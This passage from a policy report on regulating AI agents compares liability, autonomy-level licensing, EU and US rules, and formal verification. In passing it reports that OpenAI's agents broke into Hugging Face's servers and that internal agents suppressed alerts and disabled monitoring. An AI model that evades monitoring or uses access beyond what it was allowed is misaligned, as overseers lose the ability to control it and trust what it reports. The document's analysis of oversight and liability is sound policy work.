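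In an ordinary negligence suit by Hugging Face, a court would decide whether OpenAI had been careless and what the break-in cost. A nuisance order could also restrict how, or how much, OpenAI tests agents in future. It would mainly affect agents, since a model that can only answer questions can't break into another company's servers by itself. Better isolation and monitoring would add to the cost of developing an agent, even before it went on sale.

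AB 316 would probably bar OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that the agents had acted on their own. Yao's division of blame between user and developer would make little difference, because OpenAI was both. The company could still argue that it had not foreseen the attack. So far, it has replied publicly that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. American courts treat competitors' practices as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find a whole industry careless. The reply may also hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because it is hard to claim not to have foreseen a problem that every major lab recognizes.

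A defendant's knowledge of the danger is likely to matter a great deal. In California's best-known nuisance case of recent years, paint companies agreed to pay $305 million after courts found that they had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's evidence of what OpenAI knew includes the company's own publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

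Using those reports in court could lead other developers to publish less. Haykel's "carrot" is meant to prevent that by protecting companies that disclose their practices, but it would leave some victims without a claim. California's SB 53 already limits how much large developers can withhold by requiring them to report critical safety incidents.

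## Licensing by degree of autonomy, from self-driving cars to software agents

Liability applies only after an AI agent has caused damage. For road vehicles, several governments decide in advance what a vehicle may do without a driver, and they require more of the manufacturer when the vehicle does more by itself. Companies have worked under such rules for over a decade, so the car industry offers better evidence than any AI statute of how developers respond when permits depend on autonomy.

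### Where the legal line falls

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale that most regulators use.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time, ready to step in at once |
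| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

California requires manufacturers to have a permit for a Level 3 system but not for a Level 2 system.

The levels describe who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which California permitted in 2023, was Level 3 although it worked only by day, on certain freeways, at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving attempts whole journeys through city traffic, yet it is Level 2 because Tesla tells owners to supervise it. The manufacturer chooses the level when it decides what to expect of the driver, so its instructions partly determine whether licensing rules apply.

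### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* draws a similar line with its "self-driving test". To pass, a car must be able to travel safely and legally with its equipment in control and nobody monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that steers well but needs its driver's constant attention fails the test.

The UK government authorizes particular features of a car. According to 39 Essex Chambers' overview, *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorization must specify how the feature switches on and off, where and in what circumstances it may operate, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a position to take control but isn't driving. The required level of safety is at least that of a careful and competent human driver.

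The company that puts the car forward becomes its "authorized self-driving entity" and is responsible for the car continuing to pass the test. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that this entity may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two. The table divides up some typical problems, partly following the glossary in *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the British road-safety charity PACTS.

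| What goes wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The authorized self-driving entity |
| The car has a bald tire | The user-in-charge |
| The car asks the user to take over, and the user ignores it | The user-in-charge, once the time allowed has run out |
| An empty taxi blocks a road after a breakdown | The company licensed to operate cars with no user-in-charge |

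A manufacturer that moves from driver assistance to self-driving therefore takes over most of the driver's legal burden. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving, so a company can't easily gain the reputation of self-driving while keeping the lighter duties of driver assistance. Most of this has not yet taken effect, and Carrilho, in a summary updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. The evidence on how companies behave comes from the United States.

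### What Tesla told the regulator and what it told customers

Tesla's lawyers told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in letters in late 2020 that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were Level 2 systems, and that a new feature for city streets would still be Level 2 when it reached all customers. Tesla therefore needed no permit for the many thousands of owners who later tried the feature on public roads. It also did not have to file the reports that California then required from companies testing autonomous cars, which listed every collision and every time a driver had to take over from the software. Tesla still had to report serious crashes to the federal safety regulator, whose 2021 reporting order covers Level 2 systems.

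From May 2021, however, Tesla's website advertised a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about both product names for years. The judge found that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

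A judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV agreed that Tesla had broken the law, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already started calling its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. The department never disputed that the cars were Level 2 but objected that Tesla had advertised them as something more, and Tesla resolved the complaint by changing its wording.

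Level 2 status keeps a company out of the permit system, but a jury can still hold it partly responsible for a crash. Two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman standing by a parked car. The jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and 33% to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

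### How companies with driverless permits fared

Companies that sought permits gave the regulator a way to halt their operations. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 American cities, but on 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred it from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Nobody was hurt in the construction area. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and the California halt was the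 second there this year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The order applies to driverless operation. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo says it will continue testing with trained specialists on board. The same car with the same software may therefore still use the freeway if a trained specialist is in it.

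Companies are still applying for permits. In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). That same month, Nevada allowed Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous taxis around Las Vegas in its first year, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*).

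### Designs or labels

The licensing line mostly changed how Tesla described the cars it sold to the public. The clearest change to the cars themselves came from a different kind of rule. In December 2023, after the federal safety regulator had investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention. That regulator looks for safety defects at any level of automation, so relabelling the cars would not have exempted them.

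Tesla eventually built a car that can't be Level 2, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that it already carries passengers in some American cities. Tesla built it because a taxi is worth a lot more without a driver to pay, like the agent worth 200 in the opening example. The law gave Tesla no reason to build it, since going above Level 2 brought more duties.

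The line between Level 2 and Level 3 may also have led some carmakers that considered Level 3 to stay at Level 2. This effect would be hard to detect, because carmakers would make the same decision if the technology weren't ready.

### Five levels for software agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, applies the British model to software. It sorts agents into five levels by the range of tasks they handle, who decides when and how they act, and which outside tools they can use. Users would bear most of the liability for agents at Levels 1 and 2, which do narrow tasks under close supervision. More of the liability would shift to developers for agents at Level 5, which choose and carry out tasks with almost no human involvement. The brief treats the builders of the model, the scaffold and the interface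 as one group, so a victim needn't work out which of them was at fault. It would also copy the British insurance rule, under which an insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

According to the brief, strict liability might suit Level 5. At Level 4 it would depend on built-in checks, such as limits on which websites the agent can use or a required sign-off for payments. The brief is less clear about Level 3. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift toward developers at that level, but in the main text it stays with users through Level 3. The difference matters because many current products ask for approval at important steps and would probably fall at about Level 3.

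The hope in the brief is that developers would respond by building Level 3 or 4 agents with real control points, and some probably would. But the Tesla case suggests that they could more easily keep the Level 5 software and add a line telling the user to supervise it.

Interface acknowledges several limits to the comparison. Britain checks a car before it goes on the road, but nobody does this for agents, so users have no official assurance that an agent is safe. If the law excused users whenever they had little control, they might carelessly hand work to the most autonomous agent available, so the brief argues that users should keep a duty to choose and oversee agents sensibly. A car has a steering wheel and brakes, so it is fairly clear what controlling one means. Researchers have not yet agreed on an equivalent for an agent with access to a web browser, or on a good test of how autonomous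 an agent is.

### Counting steps

Osogami proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent takes without a person, which is easier to measure. The simplest version works by induction. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator assumes that sequences of T actions carry low risk and permits them. Once agents have a good record at T, the limit can rise again. A fuller version would also permit longer sequences that closely resemble ones already known to be safe.

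A rule based on an agent's actions is attractive because the agent's own software can count them. Other safety measures require knowing the state of the world, which is infeasible for an agent acting freely on the internet. Osogami also finds limits on inference compute unworkable for advanced agents. It is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins, because an agent can store its results for another agent to pick up later. Several copies can also work on a problem in parallel, and when an agent keeps learning, running it is hard to distinguish from training it.

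A count of actions depends on what is treated as a single action. A coding agent can delete a thousand files in a thousand steps, or write a short program that deletes them all and run it in one step. Osogami assumes that developers can recognize and exclude harmful single actions, which is doubtful when the action is "run this program".

A clean test record is also only limited evidence of safety. Suppose testers watch 10,000 sequences of 50 steps and see no disaster. The usual statistical bound, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of trials, so the chance of disaster per sequence could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then ran a million sequences a year, there could be 300 disasters. For wrong purchases or lost files, a regulator could accept such a bound and tighten it as data came in. Osogami's main concern is human extinction, where even one failure is unacceptable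 and no feasible number of trials would be enough.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", but few of its duties depend on that level. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems, but the heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it ranks them for a manager or rejects them by itself. Autonomy does matter in some cases, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision.

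Intended use is hard to define for an agent that can do almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone won't be enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The Commission seems to have anticipated the kind of relabelling that worked for Tesla.

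Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues find that these requirements assume control that is difficult to achieve with agents, which can work in large numbers and faster than anyone can follow. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one once the agent has sent a payment or published a document.

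They also identify a gap between the duties of a system's developer and those of the organization that uses it. The developer must design for oversight and recommend measures. The organization must assign competent people and watch for risks, but the Act does not clearly require it to carry out the recommended measures. A developer could therefore comply by supplying an approval screen, even if its customers switch it off.

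Article 14 would still favor agents that stop and ask, because they can most easily meet its requirements. But developers have no immediate reason to redesign their agents, because the 2026 amendments postponed these duties, for some systems until August 2028.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed registering agents without grading them. He released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The draft would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million American customers the right to appoint an agent there. The agent could shop, post or change settings on the same terms as the user.

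Providers would first have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), possibly by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certification body would publish standards at least as strict as the law and check periodically that agents met them. Its certificate would create a presumption that an agent complied. No single agent provider or platform could own a certification body or supply most of its revenue. A body that earned a third of its revenue from each of three agent companies would still qualify, so the draft only partly avoids the weakness of California's SB 813.

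The agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee or a lawyer. It would have to:

- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and never benefit itself at the user's expense;
- use personal data only for the task, with no advertising or profiling;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
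- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission.

Users could not waive these duties, even by agreeing to terms of service. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke them, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

The definitions, registration rules and duties in Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft do not depend on how autonomous an agent is. His office's announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), counts both software that follows preset rules and software that decides for itself as agents. The duties could still push developers to add approval steps, since asking users before acting is a simple way to stay within their expectations.

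The bill would affect architecture more directly by requiring platforms to open a separate entrance for registered agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and acts as the user. Such an agent might avoid registration, but it would also lose the guaranteed access. Hobbyists would do worse, because the draft treats someone who runs an agent purely for themselves as a provider who must register. The firm adds that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misreads a request to "book a good hotel in New York" and spends far more than the user expected.

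### One email assistant, three settings

Suppose an assistant handles 40 emails a day by reading each message, drafting a reply and sending it. In a menu, the user can choose to send the replies themselves, have the assistant send each one after they click "approve", or have it send them without approval. The model, its training compute and its test scores are the same in all three settings.

| | Drafts only | Sends after approval | Sends alone |
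|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest SAE level | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Interface's level (roughly) | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4, or 5 with wide access to other tools |
| Longest run of steps without a person, one email at a time | 2 | 3 | 120 |
| High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Depends mainly on use | Depends mainly on use | Depends mainly on use |
| Covered by Warner's draft, if it connects through a large email platform's interface? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

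If Osogami's limit were 50 steps, the first two settings would be legal but the third would not. The developer could comply by having the assistant stop after every 16 emails, or 48 steps, and ask whether to continue. The step count can also be misleading, since an assistant that prepared 40 drafts overnight would break the limit by taking 80 steps in a row, even though it had sent nothing.

A licence for the model would provide little information about what the assistant is doing on a given day, because the user can change the setting in a second. The British approach of authorizing each feature in each mode fits better. The developer could get the approval setting authorized on modest evidence, provide much stronger evidence for sending without approval, and log which setting was on. Some users would cheat by running a short script that clicks "approve", just as some Tesla owners have hung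 weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register that they were holding it.

Even a user who approves drafts in good faith may catch few mistakes. If the assistant makes a serious mistake in one email out of 200, or once every five days, a user who reads carefully and catches 90% of the mistakes lets one through every 50 days. A user who skims and catches 20% lets one through about every six days, which is hardly better than letting the assistant send emails without approval. Yet both users have the same setting, and a rule based on levels would hold both mainly responsible for what is sent. A regulator could tell them apart by having the developer plant harmless errors in a sample of drafts and count how many each user notices.

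## Rules that reward designs people can check

People who approve an AI system's work can catch its mistakes only if they can tell good work from bad. A doctor can redo a short risk formula by hand, which is impossible with the billions of multiplications behind a language model's answer. European AI law, American medical-device law and European aviation rules all make some simple or well-explained systems cheaper to bring to market than opaque ones, though they differ on which systems qualify.

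### Programs outside the EU's definition of AI

The EU's AI Act applies only to "AI systems" and, under separate rules, general-purpose models, so a program that is neither is not covered. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, has objectives and may adapt after release. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

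Whether a program counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act depends in most cases on whether it infers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program that works out its own answer from hand-typed input is autonomous enough, and the ability to adapt is optional. The Act's preamble excludes programs that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition.

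| Group | Example outside the definition | Example inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers | A spam filter trained on labelled emails |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a preset formula | An expert system that diagnoses patients from rules supplied by doctors |
| Simple prediction | A forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | A model that predicts energy use from smart meters, weather and habits |
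| Help with mathematical optimization | A trained model that speeds up a weather simulation | A robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error |

These examples favor simple programs more than checkable ones. The chess program and the expert system both depend on rules that people wrote, and a doctor could read the expert system's rules one by one. But the Commission counts the expert system as AI because it draws new conclusions from its rules. The weather model may be a neural network that nobody can read, yet the Commission doesn't count it as AI because it only speeds up an established physics calculation. Data Protection Report complained in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that the examples in the February 2025 draft had no obvious logic, and the complaint still applies to the final examples.

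Whether the Act covers a program also depends on how the developer builds it. Suppose a company wants to screen job applicants with ten readable rules. If a manager writes them from experience, the program probably falls outside the Act, even if the rules are unfair. If the company trains a model on past hires and converts it into ten rules, the program probably falls inside, because a program counts as basic data processing only if it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. An applicant's lawyer could check both lists equally easily. The company can avoid the Act by giving up machine learning, but making a learned model readable does not exempt it.

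The wording also doesn't suit how people now write software. On a literal reading, an ordinary payroll program could count as AI if a coding agent wrote it, because people may not have defined all its rules. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but its guidelines don't address it.

Lenders have the most to gain from an uncertain passage in the Commission's guidelines, which names linear and logistic regression among the established methods in its optimization group. A bank that uses logistic regression, which turns weighted facts about a borrower into a probability of default, could argue that its credit score falls outside the Act. It might well lose, since the passage concerns programs that improve or approximate optimization, and the bank's program assesses people. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

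The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act. Falling outside the Act's definition of an AI system is valuable mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for those uses. Few developers yet have much reason to give up machine learning to stay outside the Act, and none is publicly known to have done so.

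### Medical software that a clinician can review

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises clinicians, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the January revision of the FDA's guidance as more clarification than fundamental deregulation.

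Software must meet all four of the law's conditions. The table applies them to two products. The first is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble by adding up points for weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP (a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain). The second is a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests possible diagnoses.

| Condition | Heart-risk formula | Language model |
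|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyze medical images, signals or repeated sensor readings | Passes | Passes if it works only from text and single test results, fails if it also reads X-rays |
| It works from medical information about the patient or from reliable medical sources | Passes | The notes qualify, but unverified text from its training data may not |
| It supports a clinician's judgment and doesn't replace it | Gives a single answer, so it relies on the FDA's promise not to enforce the rule | Passes if it offers clinicians several options, fails if it advises patients |
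| The clinician can independently review the basis for its advice | Passes if the developer shows the formula and the studies behind it | Doubtful, unless the developer adds sources and explains how it tested the model |

The FDA normally treats software that gives one specific answer as a device. It makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate, and its examples include a heart-risk predictor. If the predictor estimated risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it, because clinicians in a hurry have little time to review the basis of a recommendation and are more likely to trust the software too much. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it follows a three-line rule that any nurse would know.

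The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. It can use machine learning and be proprietary.

In two of the FDA's examples, software counts as a device because its developer explains too little about its recommendations. In the first, a developer trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the algorithm's inputs, give details of the development and validation data, or show which variables influenced each recommendation. In the second, a program ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, but it doesn't provide the full studies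 or identify the ones that best match the patient. The mammogram developer might avoid device status by disclosing more, without changing the trained model.

None of the FDA's 32 examples of regulated software is a language model. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A developer would probably do better to have the model find the relevant treatment guideline, display the passage and mark which of the patient's details match it. A clinician could then check the advice against the guideline without understanding the model, but might still miss a treatment that the model left out. This design resembles one of the guidance's examples of exempt software, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure.

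Lawyers expect developers to design for the exemption. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to fit their software to the FDA's clarifications and, above all, to invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgment. This advice doesn't show that any developers have followed it. If they do, much of the change will be in documentation, as it was when Tesla renamed its driver-assistance software. This documentation would be more useful than Tesla's name change because clinicians could use it to catch bad recommendations.

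### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators can't rely on test flights alone. For a large airliner, engineers must show that the expected rate of catastrophic failure is less than one per billion flight hours. To show this by testing, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, using the same statistical bound as for software agents (3 divided by the number of trials). That would take 1,000 aircraft, flying day and night, about 340 years.

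Aviation regulators examine how developers built an aircraft's software. In conventional avionics, engineers trace the code back to written requirements. They can't do this for a trained network, because its behavior comes from its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out what evidence should replace the tracing, starting with systems that leave people the most control. EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

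| Level | What the AI does | EASA's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information with no link to a decision | Defined in its 2023 roadmap |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyze it or decide | General rules proposed in November 2025 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | General rules proposed in November 2025 |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Draft guidance published in June 2026 |

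The November proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI later. None of these rules is in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal, and that a second would adapt it to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can approve individual projects under special conditions, which are extra requirements for unusual technology. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency has already used its AI guidance for this purpose.

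Under EASA's approach, the developer of a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft would first declare the conditions in which the system works, for example in daylight and below a certain altitude. The developer would then show that the training images represent those conditions, test the system on images it had not seen, and check that it still works despite glare or a dirty lens. The developer would also have to explain what the pilot sees and does when the system gives a warning, and watch for declining performance in service. This evidence gives a regulator reason to trust the system within its declared limits, even though nobody can explain every output.

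In June, EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules) and Level 3. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that developers would have to justify their training data, practice scenarios or knowledge base, depending on the technique. A developer of a hybrid that combines learning with symbolic reasoning would presumably have to justify both parts. EASA would allow ready-made language models only under strict limits on how critical their tasks are. At Level 3, a separate oversight system could take over some of the pilot's monitoring.

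Symbolic AI is not exempt from AI rules just because people can read it. According to mefby, EASA distinguishes it from ordinary rule-based programs, in which engineers can trace every rule, because a reasoning engine derives its own conclusions. The European Commission distinguishes expert systems from chess programs for much the same reason.

The closest thing to evidence of a developer designing for approval comes from Daedalean, which develops camera-based flight systems. In an interview with Scerri, the company's Bas Gouverneur said that it verifies its algorithm on a separate dataset and then locks it, so the system never learns in flight. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* describes Daedalean staff aligning their evidence with EASA's guidance. A locked algorithm fits the rules better than one that keeps changing, but it is also easier to test and maintain, so the company might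 have chosen it anyway.

The benefits of complying remain uncertain. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, by Dubois, reported that the first approvals might go to software that warns of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI program manager later suggested that a traffic-detection system might be certified in early 2026. EASA's September paper mentions no completed certification of either type of system.

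The same paper contains a more direct reward for checkable work. If a company uses an AI tool on the ground, for example to help with engineering, and someone fully and independently verifies its output, the tool may not need EASA's approval. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval. The company can therefore use a tool that nobody understands, as long as it can check the results.

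### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification is the most thorough way to check a program. An engineer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10^22 years. A proof covers them all together by reasoning about the code in general, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying every a and b.

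For the traffic-light software in the introduction, a proof would rule out every bug that could show green to two crossing roads at once. It would not help if an electrician miswired the lights or a relay stuck on green. The specification could also be inadequate, because a program that turned one light green half a second after the other turned red would satisfy it even if a car were still in the junction.

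Proofs now take much less work to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. By contrast, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Even if each library took a hundredth of that work, 123 libraries would have taken about 25 person-years.

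The new proofs cover only selected security properties, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do. For example, one new proof shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. Even so, developers can now consider proofs for ordinary software that nobody would have paid experts to verify.

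### Proving the code and proving the AI

If Claude writes a payment library and a checker accepts a proof that the code has a certain property, a bank can rely on that property without trusting Claude. But the bank can't use the proof to predict what Claude will do next. Claude could still delete a customer's files during a later task.

Researchers can prove some facts about small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 hidden neurons. One property limited how the network could score the option of giving no warning when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Such proofs are harder for leading language models, partly because these models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Nobody knows, also, how to express "gives honest advice" in numbers, as engineers can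 with "far away and much slower".

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' program for guaranteed safe AI, an untrusted AI system could propose a plan for running a power grid, along with a proof that the plan keeps voltages within safe limits in a mathematical model of the grid. Operators would use the plan only if a checker accepted the proof. The AI's hidden goals would matter less, because the checker would reject any plan that broke the limits in the model. The effort needed to write proofs used to be a strong objection to this idea, but Claude's recent work has weakened it considerably.

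Critics are more concerned about the model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. Dickson also doubts that anyone with such rules could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The probability bounds that Dalrymple and colleagues accept partly allow for these problems. But a bound is only as reliable as the model behind it, and a model of the power grid that left out sabotage would give operators false confidence.

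Dickson's objection is strongest for questions such as whether a new molecule will poison people, and much weaker for software and chips, because engineers designed them to follow exact rules. AI agents that work on computers fall in between. In the Hugging Face break-in, verified software might have removed the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, but it would still have accepted the credentials they stole.

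### How law could reward proof

Aviation already gives credit for proofs of conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the industry's main software standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus had earlier replaced some tests of small pieces of A380 code with proofs. This is better evidence that developers change their designs in response to regulation than anything from the AI rules, since a developer who proves the code can avoid paying for some tests.

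A wider reward could encourage useless proofs if lawmakers exempted a program from strict liability whenever it came with a proof. Suppose a payment program causes expected harm of $10 per customer each year, $6 from memory errors that let attackers in and $4 from other faults. Proving that the program has no memory errors costs $5 per customer, while proving that it always displays the date correctly costs $1 and prevents no harm. The table shows the developer's total cost per customer under strict liability, with and without such an exemption.

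| | Strict liability | Strict liability, but any program with a proof is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | $10 | $10 |
| Proof about the date | $11 | $1 |
| Proof about memory errors | $9 | $5 |

Under plain strict liability, the developer chooses the useful proof because it saves $1. With the exemption, it chooses the useless one, and customers bear the whole $10 of harm. Aguirre's "guaranteed" safe harbor largely avoids this problem by requiring proof that a system is safe, secure and controllable, but few developers could prove all of that. Lawmakers could instead limit the reward to the property proved. For example, a developer that had ruled out memory errors could skip the security tests for them but would remain liable for everything else.

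Cheaper proofs may also change what counts as negligence without a new statute. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If the expected harm were $6 per customer, a developer could reasonably skip a memory proof that cost $500 per customer, but skipping it would start to look careless if the cost fell to $5.

Regulators could go further by publishing their own specifications. An agency that oversees payments might require that no transfer leave an account without a matching authorization, and accept any program with a proof, verified by a public checker, that it meets this requirement. People, AI agents or both could write the program, and small companies would face the same test as large ones. The agency would need engineers to write good specifications and inspectors to confirm that the bank was running the same program that had been proved correct.

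## Government purchasing rules for AI agents

A government can set specifications for the software it buys without restricting what anyone may build. Suppliers that dislike the terms can sell to other customers. The terms may still change what those customers get, because most suppliers would rather maintain one product than two.

### When a buyer can change a product

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI agents a year and keeps 30% of that as profit. The government announces it will buy only agents that keep tamper-proof logs. Adding these logs to every copy would cost the company $15 million a year, including lost sales to private customers who find the new version slow. Making a separate government version would cost $20 million. The table compares the company's yearly profit under each choice with its profit if it stopped selling to the government.

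| Choice | Government is 10% of sales | Government is 1% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Add logs to every copy | +$15 million | −$12 million |
| Build a separate government version | +$10 million | −$17 million |
| Stop selling to the government | $0 | $0 |
| Sell the old version under a waiver that costs $1 million to get | +$29 million | +$2 million |

Without a waiver, the company adds logs for everyone if the government buys more than 5% of its output, and otherwise stops selling to the government. With an easy waiver, it changes nothing in either case. The result also depends on how much private customers dislike the feature. If adding it to every copy cost $25 million, the company would respond to the larger government share by building a separate version for the government and leaving the private version unchanged. Logs run in the background, so they are more likely to reach private customers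 than approval buttons are.

One precedent is President Clinton's 1993 order that federal agencies buy computers meeting the Energy Star standard for low power use. Manufacturers soon made power-saving features common, but these were cheap to add and saved every customer money, which is not true of most restrictions on agents.

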